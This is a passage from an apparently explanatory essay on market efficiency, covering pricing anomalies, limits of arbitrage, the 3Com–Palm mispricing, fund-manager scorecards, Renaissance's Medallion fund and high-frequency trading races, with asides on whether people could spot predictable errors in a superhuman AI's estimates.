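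*On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) shows that this paradox can also be resolved without noise if the asset is worth somewhat different amounts to different buyers, as a central bank loan is to different banks. Each buyer then has a reason to do some research, because the price can't fully reveal what the asset is worth to them. The problem returns when the asset is worth nearly the same to everyone. Shares are close to this case because they pay every owner the same dividend, so random trading still seems the most natural explanation of why research on them is profitable.

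Informed traders make their money from people who trade for other reasons. For example, an owner who has to sell shares to buy a house will sometimes sell them to an analyst who knows they are worth more. Markets are efficient, to the extent that they are, because people can earn a living by finding errors in prices, so some errors have to remain. Whether a single AI would need a similar incentive is a separate question.

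In the example, about a tenth of what research could reveal is missing from the price. The market is still efficient relative to the uninformed traders. Informed traders can tell which way the price is wrong, but their gains only just cover the cost of the research.

Hardly anyone made money from the Challenger trading, which seems to contradict this. People who sold Morton Thiokol in the minutes before the suspension avoided losses of only about $114,000 between them. Someone who bought the other three companies' shares as they fell and sold at the end of the day would have made about half a percent, less than the market gained. But the engineers had learned about the seals through their jobs, so c was close to zero for them, and the dealers were already on the exchange floor that morning because they made their living there every day.

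## When are prices predictably wrong?

If Grossman and Stiglitz are right, some pricing errors must remain, but only enough to pay for the research that finds them. Economists have reported errors that look much bigger. They call a pattern in returns an *anomaly* if the accepted model of risk doesn't explain it. The high returns on small companies' stocks were an early example, and researchers have since published hundreds more.

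### Winners and losers

One of the best-known anomalies is *momentum*, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, looked for it on two American stock exchanges from 1965 to 1989. Each month they ranked the shares by return over the previous six months, bought the top tenth, sold the bottom tenth short and held both positions for six months. The winners gained 1.74 percent a month and the losers 0.79 percent, so the strategy earned 0.95 percent a month.

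They tried 32 versions, with ranking and holding periods of three to twelve months. All of them made money, and all but one of the results were statistically significant. The best version earned 1.49 percent a month.

The momentum strategy uses only past prices, so its profits contradict even the weak form of the hypothesis unless they are a reward for risk. The standard measure of risk can't explain them, because the losers moved more strongly with the market than the winners did. The winners also beat the losers by 9.5 percent in the first year and then gave back more than half of that over the next two years, which is hard to explain if they earned more because they were riskier companies.

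A trading rule can also look profitable by luck. In 1967 an economist named Levy reported profits from a similar rule, but Michael Jensen and George Bennington pointed out that he had tried 68 rules before choosing it. When they tested it mostly on other years, it did no better than holding shares. If someone tests 68 worthless rules, and each has a one in twenty chance of passing, about three will pass. Someone who searches an AI's old estimates for biases also risks mistaking chance patterns for biases.

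### Slow reactions to profits

For decades, share prices kept rising for weeks after a company announced surprisingly good quarterly profits, and kept falling for weeks after surprisingly bad ones. According to EventStudyTools' *Earnings Announcements*, Bernard and Thomas found in 1989 that shares of the companies with the best surprises outperformed those with the worst by about 4.2 percent over the next 60 trading days. This contradicts the semi-strong form of the hypothesis, under which prices should adjust to public announcements at once.

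Most of this drift has disappeared. Martineau, in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, studied about 312,000 announcements from 1984 to 2019, comparing each company's profits with analysts' forecasts. For all but the smallest companies, surprises have not predicted later returns since 2006. These larger companies' share prices now respond about six times as strongly on the day of the announcement as they did in the 1980s.

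The smallest companies, or *microcaps*, caught up only around 2016. They make up about 61 percent of listed companies but only 3 percent of the market's value, so a study that counts every company equally is mostly a study of microcaps. In 2025 two new papers reported that the drift still existed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* describes a reply by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, who repeated one of the analyses with data from 2001 to 2024. With microcaps included, the drift had a t-statistic of 2.18, just above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. Without them it was 1.43, which leaves little evidence of drift in larger companies but doesn't prove that it is zero.

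### What happens after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, found a clever way to ask what causes anomalies. They reconstructed 97 predictors of returns from 80 published studies and divided the history of each into the years that the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years since. The possible causes imply different histories:

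- If the pattern was a statistical accident, the returns should vanish as soon as the original data end.
- If they were a reward for risk, they should survive publication, because investors who read about a risk still want payment for bearing it.
- If they came from mispricing, they should shrink once traders learn of the mistake.

For the average predictor, buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest earned 0.58 percent a month in the original data. The return was 26 percent lower between the end of those data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. Statistical accidents therefore explain at most about a quarter of the original returns, and publication seems to have removed at least another third. After publication, short sellers also shifted toward the shares with low predicted returns. The remaining returns were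 larger among shares that were difficult or risky to trade. Much of the original pattern was probably mispricing, though the returns that survived publication could be either compensation for risk or mispricing that costs too much to correct.

More recent data are harsher. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published anomalies and calculated the median return per month, before trading costs:

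| Period | All companies | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The larger companies in the right-hand column account for 90 percent of the market's value. A return of 0.07 percent a month is less than 1 percent a year, and even small trading costs would use it up.

A few anomalies still did well among larger companies, with the best earning 0.66 percent a month. Chen and Welch think this was mostly luck. If all 200 strategies were worthless, chance would give their t-statistics a variance of about 1. The actual variance was 1.09, so only 0.09/1.09, or about 8 percent, of the spread reflects real differences between strategies. After they shrink each return accordingly, the best strategy's estimated return is 0.06 percent a month. Their results don't cover strategies that combine many signals by machine learning or change their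 bets over time.

Economists still disagree about how many anomalies were ever real. Chen and Welch believe that most were, and that traders have since removed them. But *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) reports that when Hou and colleagues retested 452 published anomalies in 2020, 65 percent failed an ordinary significance test. With a stricter threshold that allows for the number of patterns researchers had tried, 82 percent failed. Some of the disagreement is about microcaps, because Hou and colleagues took steps to limit their influence, and a pattern can be real in tiny companies but absent everywhere else.

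*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, from an asset management firm, finds that recently published anomalies fade more than old ones. Each later year of publication adds about five percentage points to the loss of risk-adjusted performance. This is probably both because traders now copy academic research more quickly and because researchers have run out of real patterns and report more accidental ones.

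### Being right too early

Traders correct a pricing error only if they can afford to bet against it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) points out that nearly all real arbitrage, unlike the textbook version, requires capital and involves risk, and that a small number of specialists do most of it with other people's money. When a fund is losing money, its clients can't easily tell whether its managers are wrong about the price or the price just hasn't corrected yet.

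In an example that fits their model, a company's true value is $100 million, but ordinary investors are too pessimistic and keep only $80 million in its shares. A fund that knows the shares are underpriced invests its clients' $10 million. The shares then have a total market value of $90 million, and the fund owns a ninth of them.

Then the ordinary investors become even more pessimistic and will keep only $60 million in the company. If the fund keeps its one-ninth stake, the company's total value falls to $67.5 million and the stake's value to $7.5 million, a loss of a quarter of its clients' money. But the stake will be worth $11.1 million when everyone eventually sees the company's true value.

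But suppose that for every dollar the fund loses, its clients withdraw two more. The fund has to sell shares to pay them, which lowers the price and causes more losses and withdrawals. This ends only when the fund has sold everything and the company is valued at $60 million. The clients get back $6.7 million of their $10 million. The fund was right about the company but had to sell when the shares were cheapest. A manager who foresees this may invest less to begin with, which makes the original pricing error larger too.

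Borrowed money can have the same effect. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that made many bets that small price differences between similar bonds would shrink. Slivinski's *Too Interconnected to Fail?* reports that it had $7 billion in capital before its troubles began. It also began betting on foreign currencies, although Myron Scholes, a partner and Nobel laureate, warned that it had no advantage there. It lost 10 percent in June 1998. In August, Russia defaulted on part of its debt, frightened investors rushed into the safest bonds, and many of the price differences grew. LTCM had borrowed many times its own capital, so modest price changes nearly wiped it out. Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* reports that fourteen banks and brokerage firms invested $3.6 billion that September to keep it from collapsing. The Federal Reserve helped arrange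 the rescue but did not lend any money.

LTCM is a less tidy example than people sometimes make it, because some of its bets may simply have been bad ones.

### 3Com and Palm

With most anomalies, a defender of efficiency can appeal to the joint hypothesis problem and say that the model of risk is wrong. This is much harder when two prices contradict each other. In early 2000 the computer networking company 3Com owned Palm, which made popular hand-held computers. 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm to the public on March 2 and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

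Anyone who bought a 3Com share was therefore buying 1.525 Palm shares plus a piece of 3Com's other property, which included more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, work out what the prices implied. Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145. It closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. The implied value of everything that 3Com owned apart from Palm was

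81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −$63 a share,

or about minus $22 billion for the whole company. The newspapers explained the mistake the next day, yet it lasted for about two months. Lamont and Thaler found five more cases like it among eighteen similar sales between 1996 and 2000.

The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, but few Palm shares were available to borrow. Investors could also bet against Palm with options, but the prices of those options reflected the shortage. On March 17, when Palm traded at $55, an investor who used options was in effect selling it for about $39. At that price, Palm no longer contradicted 3Com's price, and most of the profit was gone. Lamont made some money on the few occasions when the options were cheap enough, but he and Thaler doubt that anyone could have done it on a large scale. As more shares became available to borrow, short sales increased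 and the gap closed.

This explains why traders didn't correct the price of Palm, but not why anyone paid it. Lamont and Thaler conclude that the buyers were irrational or badly informed. Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, disagree. Someone who owned a Palm share could lend it to short sellers for a fee that reached about 50 percent a year in May, but 3Com couldn't legally lend the Palm shares it held. In their example, if a Palm share trades at $100 and $28 of that comes from the value of future lending fees, a Palm share held by 3Com is worth only $72. The plan to hand out the shares could also have fallen through. In an earlier study of 84 cases in which a parent company seemed to be worth less than its stake in a subsidiary, the prices failed to converge 30 percent of the time.

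These are good reasons to think that the trade was neither free nor safe. But however often people lend a share, somebody ends up owning it without lending it out. Such owners held up to $2.5 billion of Palm shares and collected no lending fees. Cherkes and his co-authors suggest that these owners may have doubted that 3Com would ever hand over its Palm shares, which would have made 3Com stock a poor substitute for Palm stock. But on March 17 the owners could have used options to get the same payoff as owning Palm until November for 23 percent less, and that payoff didn't depend on what 3Com did. Lamont and Thaler's explanation, that many buyers didn't know about the options, seems more likely.

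### Wrong but inexploitable

Anyone who could multiply 95 by 1.5 could see that Palm's price was wrong, so the price was not epistemically efficient relative to them. The error was still very hard to profit from, so the market could count as efficient in Jensen's sense. Yudkowsky calls a price *inexploitable* if nobody can profit from its errors, even the predictable ones.

His main example is housing. An imaginary town called Boomville has 100,000 houses, of which 10,000 are for sale. There are 20,000 people who believe house prices there can only go up. Another 10,000, all hedge fund managers, know that the local shale-oil business may collapse. The managers can refuse to buy, but they can't sell houses short. The optimists bid against each other until half of them give up, so the price depends only on what the optimists think.

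But if a house were clearly too cheap, any of the managers could buy it. Boomville will therefore have many overpriced houses and few bargains. A careful ordinary buyer can avoid a loss there, but will rarely find a way to profit. Where short selling is easy, traders would correct both kinds of error.

Fees and betting limits can also keep traders from correcting a wrong price. At one point in 2016, Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the presidency was 60 percent on PredictIt, an American prediction market, and 80 percent on Betfair, a larger international one. Someone who bought Clinton for 60 cents on PredictIt and Trump for 20 cents on Betfair would have paid 80 cents for a nearly certain dollar. But American law kept Yudkowsky off Betfair, and PredictIt limited each bet to $850 and charged fees on profits and withdrawals. He expected to make little more than $30 after taxes by buying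 Clinton on PredictIt. He argues that the two prices would have been the same without such obstacles.

Some people argue that markets can't price the risk of an AI catastrophe, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet. Someone who expects a catastrophe could still borrow and spend more now, but a few people doing so would hardly change market prices.

### Bubbles

Palm's price was wrong relative to 3Com's. It is much harder to show that the whole stock market is too high or too low. In 1981 Robert Shiller tried to do so by comparing share prices with the dividends that companies later paid. Let P be the price today and P* the value today of all the dividends that will actually follow. If P is the best estimate of P*, then

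P* = P + error,

and the error must be unrelated to P. (If high prices tended to be too high, investors could lower their estimates and do better.) The variance of P* is then the variance of P plus the variance of the error, so prices should vary less than the value of the later dividends. Shiller found that they varied at least five times too much.

The same test would catch an AI that guesses too high for big stars and too low for small ones, because its estimates vary more than the true amounts do.

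Shiller's test of share prices, however, assumed that investors always require the same return. In a recession they may require a higher return, which lowers prices even if expected dividends don't change. Fama mentions estimates that up to 40 percent of the variation in returns over two to ten years is predictable, but says nobody can distinguish irrational bubbles from rational changes in the required return.

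Excess movement seems to be small over short periods. Kenneth French and Richard Roll found that share prices varied 72 times as much per hour while the exchange was open as over weekends. If traders were reacting to each other instead of to news, prices should later have moved back. Fama reports that such reversals account for only about 4 percent of the average share's daily variance.

Fama later proposed a stricter test. He defined a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and he saw no reliable evidence that anyone could predict such falls. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested his claim in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40 percent or more at some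 point within the next two years.

Fama was still right about average returns. They were not unusually low after these booms, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. But Greenwood and his co-authors also found signs that a crash was more likely, such as more volatile prices or companies issuing many new shares. An investor could have earned more by using such signs to get out of some booms. This is evidence against Fama's view, though 40 booms is a small sample and researchers could have tried many possible warning signs.

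In 2026 investors are arguing about whether AI shares are in a bubble. On this evidence, a steep rise in price is a good reason to expect a higher crash risk, but isn't enough by itself to show that the shares will do badly on average.

### Which of these mistakes could an AI make?

Lamont and Thaler say that a mispricing like Palm's needs both investors who are willing to pay the wrong price and an obstacle that stops other traders from correcting it. The obstacles all come from trading. In Boomville, the hedge fund managers' knowledge has almost no effect on the price because they can't bet on it. A single AI that estimates the amount of hydrogen in the Sun doesn't need to borrow shares, pay fees or keep nervous clients. If it knows enough to correct an error, it can give a different answer, although it might still fail to use something it knows.

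False beliefs are different because an AI can have them too. An AI that learns from human writing may pick up a mistake that most of its sources make. In a market, a few better-informed traders can sometimes correct a popular mistake, but a single AI has no other traders to correct its mistakes.

Whether this makes the AI inefficient depends on the observer. If everyone shares the mistake, no person can predict the direction of the resulting error, so the AI is still epistemically efficient relative to all people. If a few specialists know better, they can predict the error, so the AI is not efficient relative to them.

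## What does the record of fund managers show?

If share prices contain predictable errors, people who look for them full time should be able to profit. *Active* funds pay managers to choose investments, while *index funds* hold everything on a list such as the S&P 500 and charge much less. According to *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026), Alfred Cowles found as early as 1933 that even the best forecasters' records were probably due to chance.

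### The scorecards

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that runs the S&P 500, publishes the best-known figures. It counts how many of the active funds on sale at the start of a period survived and beat the index for their category. *SPIVA By the Numbers* (Edwards) explains that all the other funds, including those that closed or merged, count as having trailed. Leaving out the funds that disappeared would make the industry's record look better than it was, because funds that do badly are more likely to close.

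| Period | Active US large-cap funds that trailed the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 67% |
| 2025 | 79% |
| 3 years to the end of 2025 | 67% |
| 5 years to the end of 2025 | 89% |
| 15 years to the end of 2024 | 89.5% |
| 20 years to the end of 2025 | 93% |

"Large-cap" funds invest mainly in large companies. The 2026 figure comes from Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*; the 15-year figure from *The Data on Active Large Cap Underperformance* (2025); the 20-year figure from Ro (2026), *Most stock-picking pros underperformed in 2025's market rollercoaster*; and the rest from Edwards. 2025 was the fourth-worst year for these managers since the scorecards began, but there have been only three years out of the 25 in which most of them beat the index.

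Fees explain only part of this. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty's *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* also covers accounts that managers run for pension funds and other large clients. Before fees, 67 percent of the large-cap accounts trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, and 82 percent did over ten years. Managers choose whether to report these results, so the true figures may be worse. Fees matter much more for bonds. Over ten years, 38 percent of bond mutual funds trailed their indices before fees, and 73 percent did after fees.

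In some categories, most managers beat their indices. In the first half of 2026, 62 percent of emerging-market share funds and 65 percent of funds that invest in small foreign companies did so, as did most bond funds. In 2025, 59 percent of funds that invest in small American companies and 69 percent of emerging-market debt funds beat their indices, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026).

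The success of the American small-company funds probably had little to do with finding underpriced small companies. Their managers can also buy shares in larger companies, and in 2025 the S&P 500 beat S&P's small-company index by 12 percentage points. In the first half of 2026, small companies beat large ones by 14 points, and 69 percent of the small-company funds trailed their index. Wins like these also tend not to last. Over the 15 years to the end of 2024, most managers failed to beat their index in every category, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Year-End 2024*.

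### Do the scorekeepers have a stake?

S&P earns money by licensing its indices to index funds, so it benefits when active managers look bad. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) describes a study by Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley that criticizes S&P's SPIVA scorecard. An industry council that promotes active management supported their work, so this side has a stake too.

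S&P reported that 15 percent of American share funds beat the index over the five years to the end of 2024. Cremers and his co-authors count the results of closed funds for the time they were open, weight funds by size, and compare them with real index funds, which charge fees, instead of with an index. They find that 43 percent of the money in American share funds beat the index funds over the same period.

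Weighting funds by size can change the result considerably. In 2025, 82.5 percent of the funds in one of S&P's large-cap categories trailed the S&P 500. But Ganti reports that the average dollar in that category earned 19.7 percent, more than the index's 17.9 percent, because the biggest funds did well. Clients may care most about the average dollar, but counting funds is a better way to judge how many professionals can beat the market, since a few giant funds can determine the dollar-weighted average.

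The research company Morningstar also compares active funds with real index funds, though like S&P it counts a fund that closes as a failure. In its *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026), 27 percent of active large-cap funds succeeded in the year to June 2026 and 13 percent over ten years. The ten-year failure rate of 87 percent is close to S&P's 86 percent for the ten years to the end of 2025, so S&P's choice of comparison makes little difference for large-cap funds over long periods.

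Over ten years, 25 percent of the active funds in Morningstar's study succeeded, as did 45 percent of the bond funds among them. The success rate was 33 percent for the cheapest fifth of funds and 20 percent for the most expensive fifth.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

William Sharpe showed in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) that the average active investor would trail the market even if markets were inefficient, so these figures don't prove that markets are efficient.

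Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 billion. Index investors own $40 billion and active investors own the other $60 billion. The market gains 10 percent, or $10 billion. Index investors hold the same mix of shares as the whole market, so they also gain 10 percent, or $4 billion. The remaining $6 billion goes to the active investors, who therefore gain an average of 10 percent as well. If index funds cost 0.1 percent a year and active management costs 1 percent, index investors end up with 9.9 percent and active investors with an average of 9 percent.

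This arithmetic holds whether or not prices are right. Suppose the market gains 10 percent before costs. If brilliant investors run half of the active money and gain 15 percent, the other half must gain 5 percent. Prices in this market are badly wrong and some investors know it, but the average active investor still trails the index by the difference in costs.

Mutual funds don't seem to beat the market on average. They could do so if they traded mostly against amateurs who pick their own shares, because Sharpe's argument applies to all active investors taken together. But Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that American share funds as a group held nearly the same portfolio as the whole market, and that their high costs reduced their clients' returns by the full amount.

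The argument is also about dollars, not the number of funds. If one stock in ten doubles and the other nine don't move, the market gains 10 percent, and nine out of ten people who own a single stock trail it. So most funds can trail the market in a year when a few companies do extremely well, even if the average manager makes no mistakes.

Over ten years, the average dollar in the large clients' accounts trailed the S&P 500 by 0.9 percentage points a year before fees, more than costs alone can explain. A likely reason is that large-cap managers also buy some smaller companies. The S&P 500 returned 14.8 percent a year in that decade and S&P's index of mid-sized companies returned 10.7 percent, so a manager with a fifth of the money in mid-sized companies would have trailed the S&P 500 by about 0.8 points a year as a result. This would account for most of the gap. If so, the gap is weak evidence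 of whether the managers could spot a mispriced share.

### Luck or skill?

Even if the average manager has no advantage, a few might be very good. But some will have excellent records by luck. If 1,024 people each toss a coin ten times, on average one of them will get ten heads.

S&P's *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, tracks whether successful funds stay successful. Of 334 large-cap funds in the better half of their category in 2021, only 15, or 4.5 percent, were in the better half in each of the next four years. Chance alone would have given 6.25 percent, or about 21 funds, and S&P takes the result as evidence that success is mostly luck. But of the funds in the better half in 2023, 49 percent stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25 percent expected from chance.

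Neither result is strong evidence about skill, because a fund's rank depends heavily on the kind of company it invests in. Funds that favor fast-growing companies tend to do well or badly together. In the same data, 49 percent of the large-cap funds in the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2022 were in the top quarter for the next three years, while only 6 percent of the funds that started in the top quarter stayed there. This probably happened because different kinds of company did well in the two periods, rather than because the managers' skill changed.

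Economists therefore try to remove the effect of such preferences before they look for skill. They model how each fund's returns move with the whole market, small companies, companies whose shares are cheap relative to their book value, and shares that have recently risen. The part of the return that the model doesn't explain is the fund's *alpha*.

Two influential studies used this model and a method called *bootstrapping* to find out whether any managers have a positive alpha after fees. One is by Robert Kosowski and three colleagues (2006) and the other is by Fama and French. The method works like this:

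1. Estimate each fund's alpha and its t-statistic, which is the alpha divided by its margin of error.
2. Subtract the alpha from the fund's returns. The result is an imaginary fund with the same ups and downs but no skill.
3. Draw months at random from the imaginary funds' histories, with repeats, to make new histories, and calculate the t-statistics again. Any success in these histories is luck.
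4. Do this thousands of times, and see how often luck alone gives the top funds t-statistics as high as the real ones.

If that rarely happens, some of the real managers must have skill.

Kosowski and his colleagues found that a substantial fraction of funds beat the market. Fama and French found that few managers were good enough to cover their costs. But when they added the fees back, they saw signs of real skill among the very best funds and the reverse among the very worst.

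Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, worked out why studies with similar data disagreed. They removed all the skill from real fund returns and measured how often each test still detected some. Then they added skill to some of the funds and measured how often each test detected it.

The Kosowski test finds skill too easily. Harvey and Liu set it to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, but it did so between 8.5 and 23.2 percent of the time, depending on how far down the list of top funds they looked. The test reshuffles the unexplained part of each fund's returns separately. This breaks the links between the many funds that own the same shares and are lucky in the same months, as well as the link between each fund and the market's movements. The simulations therefore understate how extreme lucky results can be.

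Fama and French avoided this by drawing the same months for every fund, but their test finds skill too rarely. They included funds with as few as eight months of returns, whereas Kosowski and his colleagues required 60. The random draws often include months from before a young fund existed, so a fund with 23 months of real returns might have only 11 in a simulation. Estimates from so few months can be very large by chance, which makes the real funds' results look unremarkable.

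Harvey and Liu measured how often Fama and French's test detects skill by giving 5 percent of the funds an alpha three quarters as large as the random variation in their returns. A fund that normally strays from its benchmark by 4 percentage points a year would then beat it by an average of 3 points, which is a great deal of skill. The test detected the presence of skilled funds at most 15 percent of the time, even with the threshold set to allow 10 percent false alarms.

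Harvey and Liu then corrected the test, for example by including only funds with at least 60 months of returns. Their results for real funds fall between those of the two earlier studies, so a few managers probably beat the market after fees.

Skilled fund managers may be rarer than they used to be. Swedroe says in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that the share of funds with a statistically significant alpha has fallen from about 20 percent to below 2 percent. He gives several reasons, including tougher competition and fewer poorly informed investors to profit from. His explanation is plausible, although he recommends index funds. If every fund had an alpha of zero after costs, about 2.5 percent would still pass the usual test by luck, so a figure below 2 percent is no evidence of skill.

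### Where the skill goes

A manager can be skilled without making clients any richer than an index fund would. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green explained how in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). They start from the fact that good investment ideas are hard to use on a large scale, because big purchases drive up the price.

Suppose a manager could beat the market by 4 percentage points a year with a very small fund, but this advantage shrinks by 1 point for every $100 million in the fund. The fund charges a 1 percent fee.

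| Size of fund | Advantage before the fee | Advantage left for clients | Manager's yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3% | 2% | $1 million |
| $200 million | 2% | 1% | $2 million |
| $300 million | 1% | 0% | $3 million |

As long as clients are beating the market, more people want to invest, so the fund grows until it reaches $300 million. At that size it still makes $3 million a year more than the market would have paid, the same as it did at $100 million, but the manager now keeps the whole $3 million.

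If a weaker manager could beat the market by only 2 points with a tiny fund, the fund would stop growing at $100 million and the manager would earn $1 million a year. Clients of both funds do exactly as well as the market. An economist who looked only at clients' returns would conclude that neither manager had any skill, although one is much better than the other and earns three times as much.

This also explains why good results don't last. Clients can't observe skill directly, so they judge it from past returns. After a good year they invest more money, and the larger fund can no longer do as well. Investors who buy last year's winners may be acting reasonably, even though those winners go on to do no better than the market.

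Some of the evidence fits Berk and Green's theory. Ganti says that successful funds tend to attract money, and Morningstar finds that over ten years the average dollar in active funds did better than the average fund in 16 of 20 categories. But if clients always moved their money as the theory assumes, the average client would match the market after fees, and Fama and French found that clients trail it by roughly the fees they pay. Too much money apparently stays in poor and expensive funds, which the theory explains less well than it explains why good funds stop beating the market.

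The result is similar to Grossman and Stiglitz's, in which traders who pay for information earn just enough to cover its cost. In both cases, people can find errors in prices, but someone who merely invests with them gains nothing. Mutual fund returns also leave out the profits of company insiders and of private firms such as Renaissance Technologies, which uses computers to trade.

### Could people correct a superhuman agent?

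Beating the market after costs is harder than noticing an error, and someone who checks an AI's estimate has no trading costs or fees to recover. So even if professionals with large research budgets can't beat the market, ordinary people may still be able to correct an AI that is far more intelligent than any investor.

A bigger problem is that the price a manager tries to beat already reflects the work of other skilled people, and often the manager's own. Suppose ten analysts independently estimate what a share is worth, each with a typical error of $10, and the price is the average of their estimates. Their errors partly cancel, so the price has a typical error of 10/√10, or about $3.16. None of the ten can improve on it. An analyst whose estimate is $11 above the price has no reason to think the price is too low, because the average already includes that estimate at the right weight.

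Suppose an AI estimates the value from entirely different evidence and is exactly as accurate as the price, with a typical error of $3.16. The best way to combine its estimate with an analyst's is to weight each by one over its squared error, which gives the AI's estimate ten times as much weight. If the analyst's estimate is $11 above the AI's, the best guess is therefore $1 above the AI's. The analyst can predict the direction of the AI's error, on average, so the AI is not epistemically efficient relative to the analyst, even though the equally accurate market price was.

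The analyst would lose this advantage if the AI had read the analyst's notes and given them the right weight. The advantage would also become negligible if the AI were accurate enough. If its typical error were 10 cents instead of $3.16, the same $11 disagreement would justify changing its estimate by only about a tenth of a cent. The failure of fund managers to beat each other is not evidence about whether a particular AI meets either condition.

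## What happens when machines trade against people?

Few mutual funds beat the market for long, but some firms that leave their trading to computers have done it year after year. The market is not efficient relative to these firms, though it may be relative to almost everyone who trades with them.

### The Medallion fund

The mathematician James Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, which is probably the most successful of these firms. Its Medallion fund began in 1988. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* describes a 2020 paper in which the finance professor Bradford Cornell found that the fund returned an average of 66 percent a year before fees through 2018 and never had a losing year. Cornell called it the "ultimate counterexample" to market efficiency. The fees eventually rose to 5 percent of the money in the fund plus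 44 percent of the profits, but a CFA Institute book review still puts the return after fees at 39 percent a year.

Luck can't plausibly explain Medallion's 31 straight years of gains. A fund with an even chance of gaining or losing each year would gain 31 times in a row about once in two billion tries. Risk doesn't explain the record well either. Cornell found that Medallion tended to do slightly better when the stock market did worse, so investors had no reason to demand a premium for its market risk. Medallion has also been through the crashes of 2000 and 2008, unlike an option seller who has so far avoided disaster.

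Renaissance's advantage on each trade seems to be tiny. Robert Mercer, its former co-chief executive, said that it was right 50.75 percent of the time. If each bet wins or loses $1, the average gain is 1.5 cents, too little to notice in a hundred bets. After 100,000 bets the expected gain is $1,500, while luck typically adds or subtracts about $316, so the chance of having lost money is about one in a million. This works only if the bets are independent and trading costs are low. The pattern in Fama's old Dow Jones data was right 51.3 percent of the time, but trading costs still made it unprofitable.

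The CFA Institute's reviewer says Renaissance's Medallion fund violates even the weak form of the hypothesis, because the fund predicts prices from past movements in prices and trading volume. That is probably right, but Renaissance keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't check how much of the profit comes from past prices alone.

Medallion's strategies also work only on a limited scale. Renaissance has kept the fund at around $10 billion for years and pays out the profits. If $10 billion had grown by 39 percent a year, it would have passed $250 billion within ten years, and the fund's trades would have been large enough to move the prices it was betting on. Only Renaissance employees may invest, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). In Berk and Green's theory, new clients add money to a skilled manager's fund until it no longer beats the market. Renaissance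 avoids this by turning new clients away.

It is therefore possible to beat the market. Simons became a billionaire many times over, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of someone who could do so. But if his computers were right only 50.75 percent of the time, they could barely improve on the market's price for any one share. Ordinary investors don't have Renaissance's methods and can't buy into the fund, so they can still treat prices as efficient.

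### Races to trade on old prices

High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and usually hold few shares overnight. Many make money by quoting prices. A firm might offer to buy a share for $99.99 and to sell one for $100.01. Whenever one investor sells to it and another buys from it, the firm earns 2 cents. But if good news raises the share's value to $100.10, the firm has to cancel its $100.01 offer before somebody accepts it, or it will lose 9 cents.

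Some computers try to trade on offers whose prices are out of date. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, for instance, related assets elsewhere are briefly mispriced, and computers race to accept the old offers before the traders who made them can withdraw them.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) counted these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Ordinary exchange records omit failed orders, so they show who won a race but not that anyone lost. The researchers obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies, including failed orders. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

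The average company in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day in its shares, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 percent of trading in these shares, but winning one was worth only about £2 on average. Six firms won 82 percent of the races, and 58 percent of the offers that winners took came from traders outside those six.

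Firms that quote prices have to charge other investors for the risk of losing a race. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about 0.005 percent of the value of a trade, or 50 pence on £10,000. They estimate that trading would be 17 percent cheaper without the races, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Faster computers can't solve the problem, because exchanges process orders one at a time and somebody always comes first. Exchanges could instead collect orders for a moment and execute them together, so that being a few millionths of a second faster would no longer matter.

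An old price is wrong in a predictable way, so anyone who could see both markets would know which way the London price was about to move. But people need about a fifth of a second to react, which is at least 20,000 times the margin by which one machine usually beats another. So a few machines can exploit the error but people can't, even though the machines don't understand the companies any better than people do.

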